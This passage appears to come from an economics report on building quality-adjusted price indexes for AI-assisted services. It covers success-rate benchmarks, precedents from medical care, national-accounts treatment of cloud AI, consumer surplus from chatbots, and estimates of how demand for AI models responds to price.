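A price index for completed jobs needs a success rate, and academic benchmarks may not provide a reliable one. Two tests come closer to paid work. GDPval, built at OpenAI (Patwardhan et al., 2025), contains tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

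In both tests, graders judge the finished work, as a buyer would. The Remote Labor Index also records what each project cost when a human did it, so an agency could weight a $2,000 project more heavily than a $50 one. GDPval's main measure is how often a model's work matches or beats the expert's, which can differ from how often the work is usable. A client may accept work slightly worse than an expert's, or may reject better-looking work because of one serious error.

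Dividing by a success rate also magnifies errors when the rate is low. In the first Remote Labor Index results, from October 2025, the best agent completed six of 240 projects acceptably, or 2.5 percent. Two more successes would have lowered the estimated cost per success by 25 percent, and two fewer would have raised it by 50 percent. A test hard enough to remain useful for several years will probably have this problem at first.

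OpenAI reported that leading models did GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. It counted only running time and usage fees, not human oversight or repeated attempts. Failed attempts can be expensive even when it takes no expert judgement to reject them. *Price per Task Doesn't Predict LLM Quality or Real Cost*, a test of many models by the software vendor Fronset, found that on some kinds of work more than half of the spending went to output that Fronset's software couldn't read.

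These tests have had little influence on price indexes so far. Only 11 models in Zhu's data have GDPval scores, and only 12 have Remote Labor Index scores. Bontadini and colleagues suggest two other measures, the length of the tasks that an agent can finish alone and its success at fixing real software faults, but consider neither broad and stable enough for a regular index. A statistical agency could commission its own set of jobs, keep them secret, and run them every month on the models then on sale. It would record the time people spent checking the work and the tokens used, which would provide the monthly token counts that Zhu's index lacked.

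### The precedent in medical care

Economists faced a similar problem in medicine long before AI. A patient with a heart attack wants to survive, but price indexes traditionally tracked the cost of a hospital day or a doctor's visit. In *Are Medical Prices Declining?*, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1998) compared that approach with an index for treating the heart attack itself. From 1983 to 1994, an index built like the official one rose about three percentage points a year faster than one that updated the mix of treatments and used the prices hospitals actually received. When they also valued the extra years patients lived, the price of treatment fell about 1 percent a year relative to other prices.

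Cutler and McClellan report dollar amounts for a similar comparison in *Is Technological Change in Medicine Worth It?* (2001). Between 1984 and 1998, spending per heart attack rose by about $10,000 after inflation, to roughly $22,000. Life expectancy after an attack rose by about a year, which they valued at $70,000. A price index that ignored survival would have shown a steep increase, even though the longer survival was worth far more than the added spending.

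BEA has applied part of this idea across American medicine. Its health care satellite account, which supplements the official national accounts without changing them, groups spending by disease instead of by type of provider. The price for a disease is the average spending per patient treated for it. Suppose all patients have an operation in a hospital for $10,000, and then half move to an outpatient clinic that charges $4,000. The average cost per patient falls 30 percent, from $10,000 to $7,000, while separate indexes for hospitals and clinics show no change. The same approach would capture the saving when clients move from a law firm to a cheaper AI supplier.

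Spending per patient isn't a quality-adjusted price, however. It rises when a costly new drug saves lives, and it falls when doctors start diagnosing milder cases. In *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*, Dunn, Hall and Dauda (2022) adjust for quality using more than 8,000 studies of how much treatments cost and how much they improve health, far more studies than most other services have. They estimate that, relative to economy-wide prices, quality-adjusted medical prices fell about 1.3 percent a year between 2000 and 2017, while official medical prices rose about 0.5 percent a year.

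### AI-supported mammography

Breast cancer screening is one of the few AI-assisted services for which a large randomised trial has measured outcomes. In Sweden, researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to screening by radiologists using AI or to the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each image. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for standard practice, and raised no more false alarms. In the interim results, using AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

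The trial didn't measure prices, so these costs are invented. Suppose a screening costs $100, including $20 for reading the images. If AI adds $3 but cuts the reading cost by 44 percent, the total falls to $94.20. Suppose also that six in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer that the screening finds or a doctor diagnoses before the next one. AI then finds 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 screenings. If the whole saving were passed on to the buyer, an agency could report any of these changes.

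| What the index prices | Change |
|---|---|
| One hour of a radiologist's time | 0% |
| One screening | −5.8% |
| One cancer found | −13.6% |
| One screening, with each extra cancer found worth $10,000 | −9.4% |
| One screening, with each extra cancer found worth $50,000 | −21.6% |

The last two rows use the method from the contract review, dividing the new price by what the better service would have been worth last year. If detecting a cancer is worth $50,000, the extra detection is worth $20.10 per screening, so the ratio is $94.20 divided by $120.10.

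Finding a cancer doesn't always benefit the patient. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of them raises the detection rate but leads to unnecessary treatment. Cancers that appear between screenings are better evidence, since many are tumours that the screening missed. They were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The safest choice for now is therefore an index of the price per screening, which falls 5.8 percent in this example. The larger falls depend on health benefits that the trial hasn't yet established.

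### Tutoring

The evidence doesn't settle whether AI makes tutoring better or worse. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the Khan Academy learning platform with an AI tutor produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, similar to the platform's gains without one. Students there seldom used the tutor.

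A price per unit of learning doesn't work as a measure when the effect can be negative. At $10 a student, the first result gives a price of $38 per standard deviation and the second gives −$27. Doubling the fee would lower the second price to −$54, as if the service had become cheaper.

Putting a value on the change in learning avoids this problem but doesn't remove the disagreement. Suppose a course costs $100 with or without an AI tutor, and the buyer values a standard deviation of learning at $200. The effect from Sierra Leone makes the course worth $52 more and lowers its adjusted price by 34 percent. The effect from the American university makes it worth $74 less and nearly quadruples its adjusted price.

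Averaging the three trials would not give a valid estimate for tutoring in general, because they involved different students and products, and final grades and mathematics test scores are different measures. Students and teachers also contribute to the outcome, so the same software can have different effects in two schools. Until a product has been tested in trials in the setting where it is sold, a statistical agency should price the lesson or subscription and publish evidence on learning separately.

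### Who should value the outcome

A consumer price index would naturally use the buyer's judgment of quality, since the index is meant to reflect what households get for their money. This works for a translation or a tax return, but less well when one person pays and another benefits. A company that buys AI customer service may value a short conversation, while its customers want their problem solved. Insured patients pay only a small part of the cost of their care, so their spending is a poor measure of what a treatment is worth to them.

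Health economists get around this by using a standard value for a year of life in good health, usually estimated from surveys or from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. A single value treats rich and poor patients alike, which seems right for public health care but isn't how a market index works. The choice of value can also dominate the resulting index, as in the mammography example. An agency that adjusts for outcomes should therefore publish the outcomes in physical units, such as cancers found or cases resolved, and show the index under several values for a healthy year.

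A price index should count only the part of an outcome that the service caused. Heart attack survival can improve because fewer patients smoke, and breast cancer survival can improve because of better drugs. If the index for breast cancer screening includes the gains from better drugs, it falls too much, and an index for the drugs may count the same benefit again. Randomised trials separate these causes well, but few services have them.

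### Outcomes that appear late

The Swedish trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its full results appeared in January 2026. Evidence on deaths will take longer. A price index comes out every month, but by the time a good measure of the outcome is available, suppliers may have replaced the version of the AI that produced that outcome.

In the meantime, an agency can use an early indicator of quality, such as the detection rate for screening or the share of planted errors caught in contract reviews. If the fee stays at $100 and the indicator suggests that quality has risen 9 percent, the adjusted index falls from 100 to 91.7. If later evidence shows that quality rose only 3 percent, the index should have been 97.1.

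National accountants can revise their figures for the earlier year, but agencies rarely revise a consumer price index. They would have to either leave the error in place or record a 5.8 percent price rise in the year the evidence arrived, when no price had changed. Adjustments that depend on outcomes observed late therefore belong in a satellite account, where revisions do little harm. The agency should assign each outcome to the period when the buyer paid for the service and record which version of the AI the supplier used, so that it doesn't attribute an old version's results to a new one.

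## Turning prices into output and productivity figures

When one business sells a service to another, national accountants use the same price index to deflate both the seller's revenue and the buyer's bill. An error in the index therefore distorts the two industries' measured productivity in opposite directions.

Value added is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, and gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across the economy. Suppose a law firm earns $100 million from a property developer and buys nothing from other firms, and the developer sells $500 million of buildings. Neither has changed its quality-adjusted prices since the base year, so the price index for legal services should be 1.00, but a faulty index shows 1.10.

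| $ million at base-year prices | Correct index | Index 10% too high | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's output | 100 | 90.9 | −9.1% |
| Developer's legal inputs | 100 | 90.9 | −9.1% |
| Developer's value added | 400 | 409.1 | +2.3% |
| GDP | 500 | 500 | 0 |

GDP is right because the developer uses the legal work to make buildings, and only the buildings are a final product. But measured output per worker is 9.1 percent too low in law, and measured value added per worker is 2.3 percent too high in property development. If the error built up over five years, it lowered measured productivity growth in law by about 1.9 percentage points a year. An economist studying AI's effects might wrongly conclude that it had raised productivity in property development but not in law.

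The errors cancel exactly here because both calculations use the same index and fixed base-year prices. With chain-linked accounts, they cancel only approximately. Some agencies instead divide each industry's value added by the price of its own output. The developer's figure then stays at 400, so nothing offsets the law firm's error in that estimate of GDP.

### When the error stays in GDP

How much the error affects GDP depends on who buys the service and where the supplier is. The table assumes $100 million of sales and the same 10 percent error.

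| Buyer and supplier | Error in GDP |
|---|---|
| Domestic businesses buy it as a running cost | 0 |
| Domestic businesses buy it as an investment, such as custom software | −$9.1 million |
| Households buy it | −$9.1 million |
| Foreigners buy it | −$9.1 million |
| Domestic businesses buy it from abroad as a running cost | +$9.1 million |
| Households buy it from abroad | 0 |

The last two rows differ because GDP excludes imports. If the index is too high, accountants subtract too few real imports, which makes GDP too high. When households buy the imports, the same error also lowers their measured consumption, and the two effects cancel. A country whose firms rent AI from American suppliers could therefore overstate its growth by missing improvements in the AI.

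Suppose the legal industry produces 1 percent of GDP and sells 40 percent of its work to households and foreigners. If its price index were 10 percent too high, the industry's measured output would be 9 percent too low, but measured GDP would be only 0.04 percent too low.

Something similar seems to have happened in American manufacturing. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) compared consumer price indexes with the producer and import price indexes for the same kinds of goods. For durable goods, the producer and import indexes rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster. If the consumer indexes are right because they capture more of the quality improvement, the accounts have understated productivity growth in durable manufacturing by about 1.4 points a year since 1997. They would also have overstated it by about 0.25 points a year in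 the rest of the economy, which buys computers and other equipment whose measured prices would be too high.

In *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators*, the same team gives a general formula for total factor productivity, which compares an industry's output with all of its inputs:

error in productivity growth = −(error in output price growth) + Σ (cost share × error in input price growth)

Legal services make up a fifth of the developer's costs, so a log error of 0.095 in their price adds 0.2 × 0.095, or about 1.9 percent, to the developer's measured productivity. The formula assumes wages are measured correctly.

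The gap between consumer and producer indexes appeared only in manufacturing. The lack of a gap in services is weak evidence that service indexes are accurate, because both kinds of index could miss the same improvement in a contract review.

An index error can also exist for years without explaining a change in growth. Byrne (2016) found that official prices missed somewhat more of the improvement in computers and communications equipment after 2004 than before. But American production of this equipment had fallen sharply, so the error mattered less for GDP. Correcting it raised productivity growth after 2004, but raised growth more for 1995–2004, which made the slowdown between the two periods slightly larger. Similarly, index errors can hide an acceleration caused by AI only if the errors are growing.

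### AI rented through the cloud

A better price index doesn't help if the accounts misclassify the spending. Suppose a law firm has $100 million in revenue and pays $60 million in wages. It can rent AI for $10 million a year or own a system that does the same work.

| $ million | AI rented | AI owned |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| AI fees recorded as a running cost | 10 | 0 |
| Value added | 90 | 100 |
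| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 40 |
| Capital income per dollar of wages | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Bontadini and colleagues argue that the two firms are using capital in the same way, and that the rental fee is effectively a payment for a "shadow" capital stock that the supplier owns. In the accounts, the $10 million becomes part of the supplier's income. Total value added is about right, but AI capital appears concentrated in technology companies, with little used by law firms. Economists who use industry data to study whether AI is replacing lawyers will therefore tend to underestimate how far AI has spread.

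The argument probably goes too far if applied to the whole fee, which also pays for the supplier's electricity, staff and profit. The accounts treat a rented van the same way. Recording rentals as running costs is a reasonable way to measure GDP, but makes it hard to trace where firms use AI.

A firm that uses rented computing to build something durable, such as a model trained on its own contracts, is making an investment. If accountants record a $10 million computing bill for that work as a running cost, they leave $10 million out of GDP.

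### What the 2025 revision changes

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for compiling GDP. The chapter on digital products in its 2025 revision, which the United Nations' *Digitalisation* gives in draft, treats cloud services mainly as a running cost but makes exceptions:

- A software licence lasting more than a year is an investment by the user, even if the software runs in the cloud. So is a one-year licence that renews automatically.
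- A long-term contract for a dedicated server counts as the user's investment if the user bears the operating risk.
- Data that a firm collects and uses in production count as an asset, which accountants usually value at the cost of producing them.

Coyle and Poquiz note that the revision also lists AI as a distinct type of software. But pay-per-use access to AI models, which Bontadini and colleagues describe as the main way firms obtain AI, still counts as a running cost. They estimate that this access generated $20 billion in global revenue in 2025. One respondent to the consultation objected that the draft didn't explain AI services. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the proposed response was to add five words to the section on cloud computing.

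These rules can make GDP depend on the form of a contract. If businesses move $10 million of AI software from monthly subscriptions to annual licences that renew automatically, recorded investment and GDP both rise by $10 million, though the software and fees stay the same. Net domestic product, which deducts depreciation, would change much less.

### An index of American AI production

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper from June 2026, try to measure AI directly instead of looking for it in industry statistics. Their index has four steps:

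1. They estimate the electricity that US AI data centres use, and convert it into hours of work by each type of chip.
2. They multiply these hours by rental rates to get spending on computing. For lack of data, they assume that half of the computing goes on training and research and half on inference, which means running finished models for users.
3. They deflate inference with an index of the cheapest model in each tier of capability. It falls 97 percent a year, or 94 percent after allowing for longer responses. A dollar therefore buys 16 times as much inference each year.
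4. They adjust training for better algorithms, which cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two thirds a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in quality-adjusted inference | – | 3,798% | 3,754% |
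| Growth in quality-adjusted training | – | 782% | 788% |
| Growth in AI production | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The paper also estimates an "AI GDP" by treating AI as a separate economy that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells services to it. By this estimate, AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025 and grew about 2,600 percent a year after quality adjustment.

The growth rates depend heavily on the method. In 2025, inference output grew by a factor of 38.5 and training output by a factor of 8.9. The published total is the arithmetic mean of these factors, which gives growth of 2,271 percent. A geometric mean, which a Törnqvist index with equal shares would use, gives about 1,750 percent.

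The choice of deflator matters more. Zhu's hedonic index, which covers all models instead of only the cheapest in each tier, fell about 56 percent between January and December 2025. With that index as the deflator, inference output would have grown by roughly 445 percent in 2025 instead of 3,754 percent.

### Is the extra output worth anything?

Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power in AI tools may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the problem and add that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks.

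The accounts of AI's business customers can help test the deflator. Suppose a law firm spends 2 percent of its costs on AI in both years. If the price of AI falls 94 percent, the firm's real AI input rises 16-fold. If the extra AI is as productive as its cost share implies, the firm's output should rise by 0.02 × ln 16 in logs, or 5.7 percent, with no change in its other inputs. If its output doesn't rise, its measured total factor productivity will fall 5.4 percent. Such a fall across many client industries would suggest that the deflator overstates how much useful AI they get, or that their own output is mismeasured.

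For the same reason, putting this deflator into the official accounts would add far less than 2,000 percent to GDP growth. Businesses use much of the AI as an input, so higher real output for AI suppliers would mostly be offset by lower real value added for their clients. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed into final products.

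They also argue that AI may have larger effects than computers did, because it could replace human labour rather than depend on it. If so, an index of capacity could give early warning of a change in tax revenue or growth, which is a good reason to publish one. But the index would measure what the AI industry could produce, so a government that used it to measure current output would badly overestimate how much better off people are.

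### Better price indexes or a separate measure of welfare

No choice of deflator makes free services count towards measured output, since zero revenue divided by any price index is still zero. Coyle and Poquiz estimate that in May 2025 only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it.

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose a companion to GDP that adds the benefits of new and free goods. They measure these benefits by offering people money to give up a service, in experiments where participants' choices have real consequences. They estimate that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US welfare growth from 2004.

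Critics reply that advertising revenue from free services is already in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that advertisers pay for the number of viewers, not for how much the viewers benefit. A harder objection is that GDP measures production, so it can include the value of free services only if someone produced that value. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) argues that households produce it by combining the free service with their own time. On that view, the value of time spent with a chatbot belongs in a satellite account, alongside home cooking.

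Price statisticians can account for a new free service by estimating its reservation price, the price at which nobody would have used it, and treating the launch as a fall from that price to zero. This keeps the calculation within an ordinary price index, but nobody observes reservation prices. The method also affects growth only when the service arrives or changes, whereas the alternative, counting the service's value to consumers as spending, adds to nominal GDP for as long as people get that value.

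For paid services, better price indexes are the right way to correct output figures. Free services need a separate measure, but adding their full benefit to GDP would mix total benefit with market value. GDP counts bread at its price, not at the most people would pay for it, so the combined figure could show free chatbots contributing more than food.

### What people would accept to give up chatbots

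Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer. In March 2026 the median user would have accepted about $11, but the mean valuation was $124.50. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus, the benefit beyond what users pay, of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the interaction of the two.

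The total depends on a minority of users with very high valuations. The fitted curve is

share who keep access at offer p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)ᵇ)

Here m is the median and b measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The published mean and median imply that b is about 0.41. The mean is the area under the curve up to a cap of $500, and other caps give very different totals.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean per month | Total per year |
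|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $500 (published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |

The curve also implies that about 18 percent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did, so it may overstate the highest valuations. Nobody in this survey had to give up anything, unlike in the Facebook experiments. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so some of the value they reported may already be in GDP as their employers' output.

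One alternative is to value free access at the price of a paid plan. If a basic plan costs $20 a month, this would add about $21 billion a year for the three quarters of users who don't subscribe. Even that is probably too high, since the median user would give up every AI tool for less than $20.

All of these figures are much larger than the $14.2 billion in global consumer revenue from generative AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite for 2025. An earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the American surplus at $97 billion in 2024. But in a small survey that December, the median respondent valued the tools at only 52 cents.

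A later survey, reported in Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. All the increase since March came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly. AI production grew about 24-fold in 2025, according to the Bank of Canada index. The surveys cover a slightly later period and leave out most of the value to businesses, but the gap in growth is so wide that household benefits have almost certainly grown far more slowly than benchmark-adjusted output.

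## Estimating how demand for a service responds to its price

Researchers estimating demand for a service often know what buyers spent but not how much they bought, so they divide spending by a price index to get a quantity. An error in the index then distorts the estimated price elasticity because it moves the measured price and quantity in opposite directions.

### What a faulty index does to the estimate

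Let π be the true change in the log of the quality-adjusted price, m the change that the index shows, and ε the true elasticity. If nothing else shifts demand, log quantity changes by −επ, and log spending changes by the sum of the price and quantity changes:

change in ln V = π − επ = (1 − ε)π

The researcher subtracts m from this to get the measured change in quantity, then divides by −m to get the estimated elasticity, ε̂:

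ε̂ = −[(1 − ε)π − m] / m

Rearranging gives

ε̂ − 1 = (ε − 1) × π/m

An index that understates a fall in price therefore pushes the estimate away from 1. Suppose the true log change in the price of AI models is −0.51 a year, as in Zhu's hedonic index, but the researcher uses a matched-model index that shows −0.07. The ratio of the true change to the measured change, π/m, is then 7.3.

| True elasticity | Change in log spending | Measured change in log quantity | Estimated elasticity |
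|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.102 | +0.172 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.070 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.102 | −0.032 | −0.5 |

In the last row, buyers appear to buy less when the price falls. The error matters for employment forecasts because, as Imas explains, an elasticity above 1 points to more hiring and one below 1 points to layoffs.

If the index rises while the true price falls, an elasticity above 1 will be estimated as below 1, and vice versa. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Their hedonic index falls 71 percent a year. Their matched-model index, weighted by tokens, rises about 11 percent a year because two heavily used models raised their promotional launch prices. If the hedonic index is taken as the true price, π/m is about −12, so a true elasticity of 1.2 would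 be estimated as −1.4 and one of 0.8 as 3.4.

Random errors in the index instead pull the estimated elasticity toward 1 when quantity is calculated by deflating spending. If the errors are unrelated to true price changes, ε̂ − 1 equals (ε − 1) multiplied by the share of the variation in measured prices that reflects true price changes. When half of the variation is noise, a true elasticity of 0.2 is estimated as 0.6 and one of 1.8 as 1.4. An estimate close to 1 is therefore somewhat suspect if it relies on deflated spending.

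Spending can be measured without a price index, so it is useful when researchers know that the true price of a service has fallen but not by how much. If demand hasn't shifted, rising spending then means that the elasticity is above 1, and falling spending means that it is below 1.

This rule fails when something else increases demand. With an elasticity of 0.8 and a price change of −0.51 log points, an 11 percent rise in demand from other causes would keep spending from falling. On OpenRouter, paid revenue grew by 2.3 to 3.4 log points a year. Attributing all of that growth to the fall in the hedonic index would give an elasticity between 2.9 and 3.7, while the estimates that Zhang and colleagues consider range from about 0.7 to 2. The rule also fails if buyers move to a supplier in another industry. Spending on law firms can drop when clients switch to contract-review software, even if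 clients' demand for reviews is elastic.

### Why prices and quantities are not enough

A perfect index would still leave the problem of identification. Write the change in quantity as

change in ln Q = −ε × (change in ln P) + s

where s is everything else that shifts demand. A regression of quantity on price gives ε minus the covariance of s with the price change, divided by the variance of the price change. Suppose a wave of mergers raises demand for lawyers by 10 percent and firms respond by raising fees 5 percent. With a true elasticity of 0.8, the quantity of legal work rises about 6 percent, and the regression gives an elasticity of −1.2. Now suppose AI lowers fees by 10 percent in a year when demand grows 10 percent anyway. Quantity rises about 18 percent, and the estimate is 1.8.

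Comparisons between products, instead of between dates, are confounded by quality, since better products tend to cost more and sell more. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI*, found implausibly small elasticities when they only compared prices and sales ranks across 7,226 toy cars on Amazon. They got more plausible estimates by following each toy through 12 four-week periods and controlling for its earlier price and sales. They also used AI models to turn product descriptions and pictures into numerical characteristics, which predicted the levels of prices and sales well but their changes poorly. The characteristics therefore did little to correct the average elasticity, but were more useful for showing which toys had price-sensitive buyers.

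### Finding price changes that demand did not cause

An instrument is something that shifts the price without otherwise affecting demand. If a drop in suppliers' costs lowers the log price by 0.10 and raises log quantity by 0.08, the elasticity is 0.8. A law firm's adoption of AI would be a poor instrument, because it can also change the speed and accuracy of the work, which can themselves affect demand.

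Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the instruments they tried for the prices of AI models worked. One used the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap models in January 2025, on the theory that it had put more pressure on expensive rivals. They tested this instrument by pretending that the event had happened in each of 26 eight-week windows. The instrument passed the usual test of strength in every window, and the result for the real event was in the middle of the range, so it was only picking up permanent price differences between models. Another instrument, the cost of hosting models of similar size, predicted which models were expensive but not when their prices changed.

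Researchers can also study a supplier's price cut by comparing its sales with those of similar products whose prices stayed the same. This assumes sales would otherwise have followed the same path. The assumption fails if the supplier cut its price because customers were already leaving, which makes demand look less elastic than it is. A temporary discount can cause the opposite error, since customers may bring forward work they would have bought anyway.

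Governments and insurers often set prices by formula, which gives researchers price changes that sellers didn't choose. In *The Effect of Patient Cost Sharing on Utilization, Health, and Risk Protection* (2014), Hitoshi Shigeoka used a rule in Japan that cuts patients' share of medical bills by 60 to 80 percent when they turn 70. Shigeoka compared patients just below and just above that age and estimated an elasticity of roughly 0.2. This comparison isolates the effect of price only if nothing else relevant changes at 70 and patients don't postpone treatment until their birthday.

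When a fee schedule changes, it matters whether the change affects what doctors receive or what patients pay. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb (2014) found that a 2 percent rise in the fees that Medicare, the US programme for older people, paid to doctors led to 3 percent more care. This result reflects how much care doctors wanted to supply, so a researcher who read it as patients' demand would wrongly conclude that people buy more when prices rise.

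Randomised prices provide the most credible evidence. If a company offers the same service at $50 to some customers and $60 to others, chosen by lottery, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The experimenter must still assume that customers don't resell the service, or find out about the other price and wait for it. The test also covers only the company's own customers, who may be unlike the rest of the market.

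### What kind of response an estimate measures

Estimates of elasticity can differ several-fold depending on how long buyers have had to react. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only 12 percent of the users of an AI model reconsider their choice in any week. By their formula, a price change has 12 percent of its full effect by the end of the first week, 47 percent by the end of the fifth and 89 percent by the end of the seventeenth. If the full elasticity were 0.87, a researcher who looked only at the first week would estimate 0.10.

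Most buyers of services probably react to price changes more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models by editing one line of code. *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare* (Jin, 2026) documents considerable inertia among cloud customers even when the alternative comes from the same provider, data centre and product series. A company with an annual contract for legal advice may not look at other prices for months, and may then take years to find new uses for cheap advice.

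A firm's elasticity also differs from its market's. Suppose ten law firms have 100 clients each. One cuts its fee by 10 percent and gains 20 clients, 15 from the other nine firms and five who would otherwise have gone without a lawyer, so its own elasticity is about 2. If all ten firms make the same cut, none gains clients from the others. Each gains only the five who would otherwise have gone without a lawyer, so the market elasticity is about 0.5. Forecasting total legal work requires the market elasticity, but firms' own price experiments measure the firm's elasticity, which is larger.

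Data on new AI models show how hard it is to separate these effects. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast 1 displaced few users of other models and might have expanded the market. Those findings cover only the weeks around each launch. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the share a model loses in its first year to newer models from rival developers. Short studies of a launch or a price cut may therefore miss much of the switching between suppliers.

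Finally, a lower price leaves buyers with more money, some of which they may spend on the same service. This income effect is roughly the service's share of the budget multiplied by its income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand for each one percent rise in income. For a household that spends 1 percent of its budget on legal advice, with an income elasticity of 1.5, the income effect adds only 0.015 to the price elasticity. But if AI raised everyone's income by 10 percent, demand for legal advice would grow about 15 percent even if fees didn't change. If fees also fell, anyone comparing demand before and after would wrongly attribute that growth to the lower fees.

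### Demand for AI models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of how token use responds to price. It uses prices and daily token counts collected from OpenRouter's website, and company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The Azure records show which models firms use and how they react to new releases. The paper estimates elasticities only from the OpenRouter data, and only for open-source models, because several companies host the same open-source model at different prices.

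The paper regresses the log of daily tokens on the log price for each combination of model and hosting company, controlling for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. All three versions of the regression use the same 32,539 observations.

| What the regression holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
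| Each model on each date, and each host's usual sales of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate doubles when the comparison is limited to hosts of the same model, as one would expect if better models cost more and attract more use. The authors prefer an estimate of 1.11, which comes from hosts entering, leaving or changing their prices while the model stays the same. Its 95 percent interval is about 0.7 to 1.5.

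Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending on tokens in the short run. Their estimate includes customers who switch hosts, and this switching cancels out when every host cuts its price. If hosts face an elasticity of about 1.1, the elasticity of total demand should be well below that. The researchers draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms take time to decide how to use AI and token use has grown enormously as prices have fallen.

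The reasoning is sound, but 1.11 is surprisingly low for identical models. Many customers would presumably leave a host that charged 10 percent more than its competitors. Slow adjustment may explain some of this, in which case the figure understates how much customers eventually respond. OpenRouter's software also often chooses the host itself, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm rather than from customers. The study also provides little evidence about the leading closed models, whose prices change in only 1.8 percent of weeks. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only the OpenRouter data, and no elasticity appears in its abstract.

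Zhang and colleagues cover closed models too. Using 11,004 weekly observations of 261 models from February 2024 to May 2026, they compare models' shares of tokens and control for capability, speed and developer. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They doubt this figure, because a developer facing an elasticity below 1 could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and earn more revenue at lower cost. Models with advantages that the data don't record probably have both higher prices and more use, which pulls the estimate down.

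One alternative estimate uses the response to models' own price changes, allowing for slow adjustment, and puts the elasticity at 0.87, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.49. Profit margins imply a higher figure. If a developer sets the most profitable price, its margin as a share of the price is 1 divided by the elasticity, so the typical margin of 73 percent implies an elasticity of about 1.4. Allowing for competition between a developer's own models raises the underlying price coefficient to 1.9. The margin method assumes that developers maximise current profit. If they hold prices down to win customers, their margins are too low and the method overstates the elasticity. All of these figures describe how customers choose among models in a given week, so they don't measure how total use of AI responds to price.

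*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, calls overall demand inelastic because customers keep buying expensive models. It also reports signs of a Jevons effect, in which cheap models spread to so many uses that total consumption soared. Neither observation measures an elasticity. Customers may buy expensive models because they are better, and use of cheap models may have soared partly because they improved.

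The survey in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people to give up AI tools for money provides a rough estimate of the elasticity for households. The elasticity of the fitted curve is b multiplied by the share of people who would give up the tools. At the median valuation of $11 a month, that is 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.2. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so actual subscribers may well be more sensitive to price.

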